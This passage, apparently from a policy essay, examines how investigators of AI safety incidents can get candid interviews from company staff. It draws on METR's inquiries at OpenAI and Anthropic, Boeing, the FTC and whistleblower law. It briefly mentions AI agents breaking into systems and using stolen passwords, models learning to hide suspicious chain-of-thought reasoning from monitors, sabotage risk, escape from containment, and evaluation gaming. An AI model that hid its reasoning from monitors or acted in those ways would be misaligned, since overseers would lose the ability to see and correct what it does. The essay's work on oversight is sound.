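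OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the public report, although it had agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. Their private report to the company had included more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The company's feedback also led to changes in structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

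In the investigators' defence, they had no legal power to demand anything, and they took no payment apart from free model access. By accepting a narrow inquiry, they gained access while OpenAI was still investigating. They then used each visit to show what was missing, and OpenAI responded by giving them more data and four more days, which made the final report much better. If they had refused in July, the public might have had only OpenAI's account.

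Wijk and colleagues also admit to a conflict of interest in a footnote. METR depends on good relationships with companies, and they were conscious that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These considerations affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though the team stands by its substantive claims. An employee in an interview is in a similar position, since they also have to think about how an answer will affect their relationship with the company. Wijk and colleagues deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers should take the report's wording a little less at face value.

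On the whole, the investigators seem to have been right to accept the arrangement. Their answers about the agents are well supported, and they are open about the gaps. The arrangement would do harm if people mistook it for a full inquiry into the incident, or if companies came to treat six days and seven questions as enough. Cotra, one of the three investigators, has said that outsiders shouldn't have to rely on companies choosing to bring them in or share data.

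### Follow-up questions at Anthropic

METR had used staff differently a year earlier, when Anthropic asked it to review a report on "sabotage risk", the danger that an AI system acting on its own might contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR agreed. METR was reviewing a company's argument rather than an incident, but the review shows how questioning people can correct a document.

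METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a checklist of assumptions that the reviewers asked Anthropic to confirm, each with a brief explanation. Several concerned the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If developers penalise a model for what it writes there, it may learn to leave out suspicious reasoning while still acting on it, which would make that reasoning harder to detect by monitoring the text.

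Anthropic first replied that its training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the chain of thought. METR asked for details about the basis for this answer, which prompted Anthropic to look again. It found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. A promise of confidentiality would not have helped, because the error came from an internal miscommunication and whoever gave the first answer probably believed it.

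METR also wanted to compare the company's answers with what individual employees believed. Anthropic let it hold structured interviews with staff who had not seen the checklist responses, a good precaution because they could not simply repeat them. The company used Slack to invite volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is very little evidence about a whole company. The correction on training pressure came from METR's request for details, one of the follow-ups it pursued in writing and in calls with staff.

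METR also asked whether there had been any whistleblowing about the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic answered that its whistleblowing policies covered the report, and that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its safety policy related to sabotage risks or mitigations. This answer was narrower than the question. Even a plain "no" would have been hard to interpret without knowing how willing staff were to report. METR separately recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, so that a claim to have found nothing concerning would be more convincing.

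The Anthropic review took about ten weeks, which gave the reviewers time to question an answer, wait for the company to check it, and question it again. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen specific questions for METR (2026), a review of a later sabotage report published in March.

### What METR asks for now

METR published its proposal for investigating incidents on July 28, 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, one day before it agreed much narrower terms with OpenAI. Besides interviews with staff, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, and search the training data for similar incidents. It also wants them to have complete transcripts or working copies of the test environment. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months but accepts that a smaller one could establish basic facts sooner.

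The proposal would have covered much of what the OpenAI inquiry left out, including which safeguards were active, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause. But its central questions, as The Decoder lists them, are about the AI system. They do not include why staff who saw a warning decided as they did, so an investigator with all the access METR wants could interview the on-call team and ask only about the agents.

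METR's next incident inquiry has wider terms. In September 2026 Anthropic engaged it to investigate the break-ins by Claude models, for an initial eight weeks that the two can agree to extend. The Straits Times reports that METR would get transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that Anthropic would permit employees to share confidential information with it. This permission removes one reason to hold back, the fear of breaching a contract, but employees may still worry about a promotion or a friend on the same team.

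Terms still vary between METR's projects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. The reviewers expect future engagements to have different terms.

METR now also seeks the right to tell readers whether a company has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depend significantly on the redacted material. It used that right in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust. Investigators could ask for a similar right to publish how many employees they asked to interview, in which roles, and how many of those they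 were able to question.

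## Choosing who asks and who is interviewed

An engineer who saw a colleague dismiss an alert may describe it freely to one interviewer but not mention it to another. That choice depends largely on what the interviewer can do with the answer and who else could later obtain it.

| Interviewer | What staff risk by talking | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | A promotion or a place on the team, sometimes at the hands of someone who shares the blame | Knows the work and can ask within hours |
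| Company lawyer | Discipline, or the company passing their words to a government | Can reach any employee and most documents |
| Hired law firm | Much the same, because the company is still the client | Practised at interviewing, and outside the chain of command |
| Outside evaluator | Breaching a confidentiality agreement, or colleagues recognising them in a published report | Understands AI systems and has no direct say over careers |
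| Government investigator | Legal trouble for the company, and possibly for themselves | Can often compel answers |

An interviewer's expertise affects what they can learn from employees. Homewood and colleagues consider law firms skilled at interviewing but doubt that they know enough to assess advanced AI systems. Evaluators such as METR have that knowledge, but in 2025 they had no experience of compliance reviews. An engineer could deflect a lawyer's question with a true but irrelevant remark about how the test environment works, which an evaluator would probably challenge. A law firm and an evaluator could work together, though Homewood and colleagues warn that this can blur who is responsible for what. It could also confuse the engineer being interviewed, who would need to know which interviewer might pass on the answer, and to whom.

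Homewood and colleagues rate reviewers on expertise, reputation and ability to handle secrets, but not on how much staff would tell them. In Milliken's interviews, all 34 people who had kept something from a boss described it to outside researchers, which hints that staff might also talk to outside reviewers. But those researchers were not investigating anyone's employer.

### The warning that company lawyers give

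In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the tax authorities wanted to see what employees had told a drug company's lawyers during an internal inquiry into payments to foreign officials. Lower courts had disagreed about whether such conversations counted as lawyer-client communications, according to Loyola University Chicago's *The Need for a Modified Upjohn*. The Supreme Court ruled that attorney-client privilege covered them, so the company could refuse to disclose them. The privilege doesn't extend to the underlying facts, so a government investigator can still ask the same employee what happened.

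The privilege also belongs to the company alone. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Avoiding the Pitfalls of Internal Corporate Investigations* (2023) explains that the company can waive it and give government investigators what employees said, including anything incriminating. Lawyers therefore begin with an *Upjohn warning*, usually telling the employee that they represent the company and not the employee, that the conversation is privileged, that the company can decide on its own to disclose it, and that the employee should keep it confidential.

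The Association of Corporate Counsel advises lawyers to discuss the warning before asking any questions, and prefers that the employee acknowledge it, for example with a signature. In practice, lawyers typically give the warning orally, according to Clabby and Sterling's *Keep This Between Us and the Government*.

An employee who understands the warning has good reason to hold back. The lawyer can't promise confidentiality, because the interview is meant to gather information for the company. This may not bother an engineer who only saw the alert come in, but the engineer who dismissed it has just learned that the lawyer doesn't represent them and that the company could give their statements to a regulator to help its own case.

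Anti-Corruption Report's *Crafting and Delivering Effective Upjohn Warnings* observes that a solemn speech about who holds the privilege may not produce the disclosure a lawyer wants, and Clabby and Sterling note that company lawyers do not want to scare employees off. These are practitioners' impressions, so they don't show how many answers employees withhold because of the warning. Giving the warning unclearly would be a poor solution, because the employee would face the same risk without knowing it.

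An employee who hears no warning does not necessarily face less risk. According to Loyola University Chicago, it is unclear whether compliance staff, who also conduct internal investigations, have to give employees similar notice. If an AI company's head of safety informally asks an engineer about an incident and no lawyer is involved, the conversation may not be privileged, in which case a court could demand the notes.

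Fear of lawsuits can also affect what staff write before any interview. In a May letter to Sam Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) quoted a report that employees had stayed out of a Slack channel about a potential investment because they worried their comments "might wind up in court." The subject was Altman's possible conflicts of interest, not safety, but an engineer could have the same worry about a channel about an incident. The investigator would then find little in the messages and depend even more on interviews, where the same fear applies.

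### WilmerHale at OpenAI

OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, and decided to rehire him four days later. In December, OpenAI (2023) announced that a committee of two directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had interviewed several law firms and chosen WilmerHale to review what had happened. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with members of the previous board, executives, the previous board's advisers and other witnesses.

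OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown in trust between the previous board and Altman had led to his removal. It found that the board had not acted out of concern about safety, security, the speed of development, the company's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers and partners. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal."

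OpenAI did not publish an investigation report. OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reported that the lawyers submitted one, but OpenAI's announcement mentions only briefings to the committee. The summary also leaves out how many ordinary employees WilmerHale interviewed, who chose them, what the lawyers promised them and whether anyone declined. OpenAI thanked "many" employees for cooperating but gave no number.

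These omissions matter because the board had decided to rehire Altman before it hired WilmerHale. Any employee with a complaint about him had to take it to lawyers working for a board committee while he was running the company. Some may have done so anyway, but readers cannot judge from the summary how likely that was.

The finding about safety is about why the previous board acted, which the former directors could explain even if every employee kept quiet. It doesn't establish that staff had no safety concerns, or that OpenAI had no AI safety incidents.

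### Gladstone AI's private conversations

Also in March 2024, the company Gladstone AI published a report on the national security risks of advanced AI, which the US State Department had commissioned. Gladstone spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*. The report quoted private comments from some employees without naming them or their companies.

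One person worried that their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another thought their lab's containment measures would not stop a highly capable system from escaping its control. Many technical staff privately thought security at leading labs was too weak to keep a sophisticated attacker from stealing their work. An expert with "direct knowledge" of one lab's practices believed it was gaming its safety evaluations by adjusting models to pass them.

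Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that many of these people expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they went public. This fear is different from fear of losing one's salary, and it may be strongest among people who still attend important meetings. Gladstone offered them a way to pass on a concern without giving up their place in those meetings.

The Gladstone conversations show that some lab staff will criticise their employers to outsiders who keep them anonymous. They are much less useful for working out what went wrong at a particular company, because most of the published concerns are judgements about a lab's general approach. The claim about gaming evaluations is more specific, but without the lab's name nobody outside Gladstone can check it against records, and the lab cannot answer it. Perrigo also doesn't report how many of the 200 worked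 at AI labs or how Gladstone found them. If worried staff were more eager to talk, the excerpts would make the labs look worse than a typical employee thinks they are.

An incident investigator could offer the same privacy but would have to collect more detail. If someone said "containment is insufficient", the investigator would need to ask which test the person had in mind, when it ran and who else was there. Each answer would make the account easier to check but also make the person easier to identify.

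### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

A government agency can question people who would not volunteer. On September 30, 2026, a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, announced an investigation of the AI industry. The agency planned to compel testimony from executives at leading AI organisations, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that in mid-October the agency sent both companies demands for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

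On October 26 the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify. An FTC spokesperson told Curi (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*) that individuals at other AI companies had also received demands, but gave no details. As of November 4, the FTC had not publicly named the Anthropic executives, set a date for their testimony, or announced formal action against either company, according to *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (Infobae, 2026).

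A legal demand makes it harder to decline an interview, but it does less to prevent deflection and scripted answers. Executives will probably bring lawyers and rehearsed wording, and they have a lot to protect. Infobae notes that the demand to Anthropic came on the same day the company filed to go public. An executive may also not know why an on-call engineer let a test continue at two in the morning.

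An engineer might be more cautious with the FTC than with any other interviewer. BNN Bloomberg reported that in September the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks. An engineer who wrote such instructions would find it hard to believe that the FTC was asking about them only to learn from the incident.

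The FTC's plans also included METR, which should worry employees who have spoken to it in confidence. METR can promise not to volunteer an employee's name, but it may not be able to refuse a valid legal demand for it. Nothing so far suggests that the FTC wants interview notes. Still, before the first interview, any evaluator should decide how it would respond if an agency asked for its notes, and tell employees what it decided.

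An outside evaluator working with an experienced interviewer seems best for questioning ordinary staff in most incident reviews. Compelled interviews make more sense for people who refuse to talk, and for questions about what senior managers knew. Managers can still collect basic facts in the first few hours, as long as nobody treats those conversations as the whole inquiry.

### Boeing and the 25 names

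A good interviewer can still learn nothing by talking to the wrong people. On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 Max 9 ten minutes after it left Portland. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US air accident investigator, wanted to know who had worked on the plug and what they had done. AVweb's *NTSB Chair Not Pleased With Boeing's Cooperation On Door Plug Probe* reports that Boeing had initially suggested the work might be undocumented. If it was, the NTSB would have to rely mainly on the workers for this information.

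On March 6 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that a team of 25 people and a manager dealt with doors at Boeing's factory in Renton. The NTSB had not been able to interview the manager, who was on medical leave. Investigators had asked for the names of the other 25 but still did not have them two months after the accident. Boeing supplied the names after the hearing, according to the Anchorage Daily News article *Boeing isn't fully cooperating in investigation of Alaska Airlines fuselage blowout* (2024).

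Boeing disputed Homendy's account. In a statement quoted in OPB's *NTSB says Boeing is withholding key details about door plug* (2024), a spokesman said the company had early on given the NTSB the names of employees, including door specialists, "who we believed would have relevant information."

Both accounts can be true. A list chosen by the company limits an investigation even if the company acts in good faith. The NTSB could speak only to people Boeing already thought relevant, and had no way to find a mechanic whom head office had overlooked. A company acting in bad faith could also send the same list with the same explanation.

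An AI company asked to suggest interviewees would probably offer senior people who explain things well and whose views it knows. It is less likely to suggest junior staff, people who have argued with management or people about to leave. Anyone it does suggest will know that the company picked them, and may feel they are there to represent it. The nine researchers whom METR and Redwood met at OpenAI suited that inquiry's narrow questions, but they would have been a poor choice for finding out why staff let the test continue.

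Investigators should therefore draw up their own list of interviewees. They can ask for the names of everyone on the relevant teams, then add names from on-call rotas, alert records, message threads and records of who had access to the system. At the end of each interview, they can ask who else would know. The company may need to correct the list, because job titles can mislead, but it should explain why it wants to remove anyone.

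Naming people can also make them less willing to talk. AVweb noted that a Justice Department criminal investigation might be making Boeing employees reluctant to cooperate. Homendy later raised a related concern, that the attention to individual workers' names could discourage Boeing staff from talking to the NTSB. The NTSB looks for causes and does not prosecute anyone, but that does little to reassure a mechanic if another agency is looking for someone to charge.

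Investigators can request a list of the whole team so that they don't single anyone out. They can then contact people directly, without telling the company whom they have picked, and leave names out of the published report. Interviewing more people than necessary also helps, because being interviewed then doesn't mark someone as a source.

### How many people to interview

Choosing people at random also prevents the company from steering the choice, and nobody can infer that those chosen are under suspicion. Random selection is most useful for finding incidents the investigator has not heard of. When the incident is already known, it makes more sense to start with the people who were on duty and then add a random group.

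Suppose three people in a team of 40 know of an incident, and an investigator interviews ten of the 40 at random. The probability that the investigator misses all three is 30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38, or about 41%, which leaves a 59% chance of interviewing at least one of them.

Someone the investigator reaches may still stay silent. Suppose each of the three has a 50% chance of disclosing the incident if interviewed, independently of the others. The chance that at least one speaks is then 50% if the investigator reaches one of them, 75% for two and 87.5% for three. The table multiplies each of these chances by the chance of reaching that number of people. It does the same for 20 interviews and a disclosure rate of 80%, where the chances that someone speaks are 80%, 96% and 99.2%.

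| People reached who know | Chance, 10 interviews | Reached and someone speaks (50% each) | Chance, 20 interviews | Reached and someone speaks (80% each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.1% | 0% | 11.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 44.0% | 22.0% | 38.5% | 30.8% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 10.2% | 38.5% | 36.9% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 1.1% | 11.5% | 11.4% |
| Total | 100% | 33% | 100% | 79% |

So the smaller inquiry uncovers the incident a third of the time, and the larger, more trusted one uncovers it about four times in five. Doubling the smaller inquiry's interviews without improving disclosure would raise the chance of uncovering the incident to 58%. Raising disclosure to 80% with only ten interviews would raise it to 50%. At the 25% disclosure rate that Ong and Weiss found among students promised confidentiality, ten interviews would uncover the incident 18% of the time.

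The three might have agreed to speak or stay silent together, perhaps because they share the blame. The investigator then hears of the incident only if the interviews reach at least one of them (59%) and the group has decided to speak (50%). The chance of both is 0.589 × 0.5, or 29%, down from 33% if they decide independently.

That loss is small, but it grows with the number of interviews. If the investigator interviewed all 40 people, the chance of learning about the incident would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, if those who knew about it decided independently whether to talk, but only 50% if they had a pact. More interviews can't overcome a pact, so the investigator would have to make it safer for the group to talk or find the evidence in records. Homewood and colleagues' concern about a "code of silence" is therefore most serious for inquiries that interview the most people.

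Narrowing the interview list to people who could have seen the incident can help more than lengthening it. Suppose access records show that only 12 of the 40 people could have seen the incident, and all three who know are among them. Ten random interviews from those 12 must reach at least one of the three, since only two people go uninterviewed. If each person who knows independently has a 50% chance of disclosing the incident when interviewed, the interviews uncover it 81% of the time, compared with 33% for ten random interviews across the team. A poorly chosen list can lower the chance of finding out. If the company supplies 20 names and only one of the three is on the list, ten random interviews from it uncover the incident 25% of the time. If none of the three is on it, the chance is zero, however candid everyone is.

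Access records can mislead too, because they omit anyone who heard about the incident at lunch or watched over a colleague's shoulder. An investigator who can do ten interviews might choose seven people from the access list and three from the rest of the team.

### Former staff and contractors

A list of current employees leaves out people who have left, and some may have left because of what they saw. Former staff no longer need a promotion, and the list of signatories to the "Right to Warn" letter suggests that they are more willing to criticize under their own names. But they may still own equity, be bound by an exit agreement or want work at another AI company. Some will have a grievance, which is a reason to check their accounts but not to exclude them. They cannot report on anything that happened after they left, so they are most useful for describing events during their time there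 and how the team really worked.

Contractors are easy to miss because they may not appear in the staff directory. They may have reviewed the transcripts in which a model's odd behaviour first showed up, or kept the servers running. They may also have more to fear from an interview, because a company can often end a contractor's assignment more easily than it can dismiss an employee. The anonymous hotline that OpenAI announced alongside the WilmerHale findings was open to both contractors and employees, and an interview list should include both too. Access records are a good place to start looking for contractors, since they need accounts to do their work.

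### Interviewing before accounts converge

People who discuss an event can pick up details from each other and later remember them as their own. At an AI company this can start within hours, in the chat channel where engineers try to work out what went wrong. A few days later the team may hold a review meeting and write a shared account. That is good engineering practice, but afterwards an investigator may hear the same story from eight people, even if none of them lied or agreed on what to say, and not know how many of them saw the incident.

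In the Boeing case, two months passed before the NTSB had the full list of names. That gave the team of 25 plenty of time to discuss the widely publicized door incident with each other, and gave anyone who was worried time to find a lawyer.

Investigators can't stop colleagues from talking to each other, and asking them to stay silent about an incident could discourage them from reporting it elsewhere, so it is more practical to get individual accounts early. A company can ask everyone involved to write down what they personally saw and did before the review meeting, and to keep that note unchanged. Investigators can then interview the key people briefly, all on the same day, so that those interviewed first have little chance to brief the others. If investigators arrive after the meeting, they can still ask each person what they knew before it and whom they have spoken to since.

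## Protecting the people who answer

Investigators who reach the right engineer early still have to make it safe for them to talk. They can offer several kinds of protection, each of which addresses only some of the engineer's fears.

| Protection | What it does | What an employee may still fear |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Nobody learns who gave an answer | Colleagues recognising the story (and no face-to-face interview can offer it) |
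| Confidentiality | Only the investigator learns who gave an answer | A court or agency demanding the notes |
| Legal privilege | Courts and agencies usually can't obtain the statement | The holder of the privilege giving it up, as a company can |
| Immunity or amnesty | Whoever grants it won't punish people for what they admit | Punishment by anyone else, such as a prosecutor |
| Ban on retaliation | Employees can seek a remedy if their employer punishes them for talking | Their colleagues' disapproval, or having to prove the employer's motive |
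| Release from confidentiality agreements | The company can't treat the conversation as a breach of contract | Dismissal on some other ground |

Confidentiality can fail in a small team. If four people were on call and one argued for stopping a test, a report that mentions the argument identifies that person to the other three.

WilmerHale's review of Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

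### Confidential testimony and accountability

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. The board that investigated the accident let NASA employees speak in private and promised to keep their statements from NASA and the public, so an engineer could criticise a manager without the manager reading the criticism.

Some members of Congress objected that they couldn't hold NASA's managers to account if they weren't allowed to read the testimony. They had a point, because when testimony is confidential, readers can't check whether it supports the inquiry's findings, and managers whom the inquiry criticises can't answer their accusers.

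The board went on to blame NASA's culture as much as the piece of foam that had struck the shuttle's wing, which suggests that witnesses were frank. But the board also had emails in which engineers had asked during the flight for pictures of the wing, so its report doesn't show how much the promise of confidentiality added.

The US Air Force deals with this conflict by holding two inquiries into a serious crash. A safety board takes privileged statements to find the cause, and another board gathers its own evidence for a public report. An AI company could similarly have outside evaluators hear staff in confidence, and require anyone considering discipline to start again from the logs and fresh interviews. The second interviews would probably be less candid, but nobody would be disciplined based on what they told the evaluators.

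In England, the law generally prohibits the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which has investigated risks to patients since 2023, from disclosing what witnesses tell it. This protection, called a "safe space", has exceptions, including one for a serious and continuing risk to patients. The High Court can also order disclosure, after weighing the interests of justice against the risk of deterring future witnesses. Patients' advocates have worried that families could be kept from learning the truth about what happened to a relative.

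An AI evaluator can make the same promise of confidentiality, but it lacks the legal protection that supports it. If a court ordered METR to hand over its interview notes, METR couldn't rely on a statute requiring the judge to consider how the order would affect future inquiries.

### Immunity and amnesty

American pilots who break a rule by mistake can get limited immunity by reporting the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. They send the report to NASA, which has no power over their licences and removes identifying details before sharing what it has learned. If the Federal Aviation Administration hears of the violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence.

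To qualify for the immunity, the pilot must have reported within ten days and must not have been found in violation during the previous five years. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, so it is most useful for near misses. The system also relies on voluntary reports, whereas an engineer questioned by an investigator after a serious break-in would be more like a pilot after an accident, whom the immunity doesn't cover.

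Companies can offer an amnesty of their own. Siemens did so in 2007 and 2008 during bribery investigations, as did Volkswagen in 2015 after admitting that software in its diesel cars had cheated emissions tests. Both promised not to dismiss or seek damages from staff who came forward by a deadline. The offers excluded the most senior managers and could not stop prosecutors from bringing charges.

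An amnesty with a deadline gives employees a reason to come forward before a colleague names them, which could break a pact of silence. Excluding senior managers from the amnesty also makes sense if the aim is to learn what they knew. But an amnesty suits bribery better than decisions made in good faith. Offering one to an engineer who let a test continue at two in the morning could sound like an accusation.

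There is little evidence that these schemes made people more candid. Neither Siemens nor Volkswagen could know how many employees had something to tell, so the number who came forward doesn't give a disclosure rate. Pilots' heavy use of the reporting system shows that they trust it, but not how many would have reported without immunity. None of these schemes had a comparison group. Ong and Weiss's experiment had one, but it compared anonymity with confidentiality. Similar evidence is missing for privilege, amnesty and releases from confidentiality agreements.

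### What the law covers

Suppose an engineer tells METR that a colleague dismissed an alert, and the company fires the engineer for saying so. The table shows how far four laws and bills would help the engineer, depending on who asked the question. Each law or bill also sets conditions on what the answer must reveal.

| Law | Status in late 2026 | A government body asks | A manager or internal investigator asks | An outside reviewer asks |
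|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Covered if the state attorney general or a federal authority asks | Mostly covered | Not covered |
| California's general whistleblower law | In force | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Extended to the AI Act in August | Probably covered | Covered through the company's reporting channel | Doubtful |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in Congress | Would be covered | Would be covered | Arguable if the company hired the reviewer |

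SB 53 protects the disclosure of information, so it shouldn't matter whether an employee volunteers it or answers a question. But the protection depends on who receives the information. The text on FindLaw lists the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. METR is not on the list. SB 53 also bars companies from using contracts to stop employees from going to anyone on the list, but it leaves companies free to forbid employees from talking to METR.

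California's general whistleblower law protects employees who answer any public body conducting an inquiry, if they reasonably believe the information reveals a breach of the law. This applies even when passing on such information is part of their job. The law also forbids employers from retaliating against someone they think *may* go to the authorities. An engineer punished over a talk with METR might have a case if the employer feared the engineer would go to the attorney general next, though that motive would be hard to prove.

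An employee's simplest precaution may be to send the attorney general the same account they give the reviewer. They would then have made a disclosure to someone on the list, provided its content qualified. But the Institute for Law & AI points out that the outside channels are not required to offer anonymity or confidentiality, and SB 53 does not explicitly protect going public, even in an emergency.

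Protection also depends on what the employee reports. SB 53 covers reports of a specific and substantial danger only if the danger results from a "catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a foreseeable risk that one incident will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of a few listed ways. An engineer who sees an agent use a stolen password is unlikely to know whether it posed such a risk.

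It can be hard for an employee to report that a large developer has broken its own published safety framework, because many of the commitments in these frameworks are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept many of its commitments, and so would an employee deciding whether a dismissed alert broke a promise to act "as appropriate".

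SB 53 helps employees challenge retaliation. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A judge deciding whether to temporarily block a punishment must consider the chilling effect on other staff. However, the Institute for Law & AI notes that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is negligible for a large AI company. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

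SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Officers and directors must see the reports at least quarterly, except that a report accusing one of them is not shared with that person. The Institute for Law & AI warns that companies could probably identify who wrote a report, especially if few people may use the channel, and that the law does not explicitly forbid them from trying. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel but "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation, so someone who reports an honest hunch and is then identified could have no legal claim if the company retaliates.

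The channel is mandatory only for companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026 the institute counted OpenAI as the only company publicly known to meet both conditions.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills setting standards for third-party audits and independent assessments of AI systems, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). Anyone planning a review there should check whether those laws protect staff who answer an auditor's questions.

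Until August 2, 2026, people who reported breaches of the AI Act through the European Commission's tool had to rely mainly on confidentiality for protection, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Since then, the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which bans retaliation, has covered these reports. The directive protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees, but a guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu cautions that some member states may be slow to apply it. AIWI adds that it protects people whose contracts fall under EU law, so most staff in San Francisco can't count on it.

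The directive protects people who report through specified channels, and it isn't clear that an interview with a reviewer counts as one. A company might be able to close this gap by having the reviewer run its internal reporting channel during the inquiry, since the directive allows a third party to do so.

The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the leading proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. He tried to fast-track it in late September, but it was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

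The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would suit the engineer better than SB 53 does. It would cover former employees and contractors, and it would protect reports that a company had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. A dismissed alert could fit that description without anyone having to predict 50 deaths. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call the bill the strongest of the current federal proposals. Employees who won a case would get their jobs back with double back pay, and no contract could waive their rights.

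The bill would also expressly protect people who testify or assist in an investigation by Congress, a regulator or a law enforcement agency. Answers given to outside reviewers are less clearly covered. The bill would protect answers given to someone "working for the employer" whom the employee reasonably believes has authority to investigate. A law firm the company hired might qualify. METR would have a weaker claim to qualify after an inquiry like the one at OpenAI, for which it took no payment beyond free access to models.

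Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That bill was still unfinished in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Congress could also weaken existing protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a House proposal would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Employees might then have to learn a new set of protections during an inquiry.

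### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Where the law does not protect them, staff depend on their company's own policies. OpenAI says it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. Such a policy protects an employee's opinions, but the company can still object to how the employee handled information when expressing them. A dispute over this issue began in the autumn.

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR. Wang, a program manager on the safety team, had no reported role in that investigation, but KJZZ credits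 her with coining "pacing", the term for slowing AI development that more than a thousand staff at AI companies had endorsed in a July letter.

All three had publicly criticised the direction of AI. The blog thezvi quotes Korbak writing, while still at OpenAI, that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so.

The researchers responded on October 8 in a joint letter and separate posts. Korbak wrote that the company had told him, without details and never in writing, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job." He believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni was told in an exit call that the reason was speaking too much to outside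 safety organisations. Balesni took this to imply a leak of company secrets and denied leaking any. The letter says Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Wang's case was different. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department hadn't done so. The letter says that when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive message, she told an executive.

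The three also denied being the source of a press article about how hard OpenAI's newest model was to monitor. They said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

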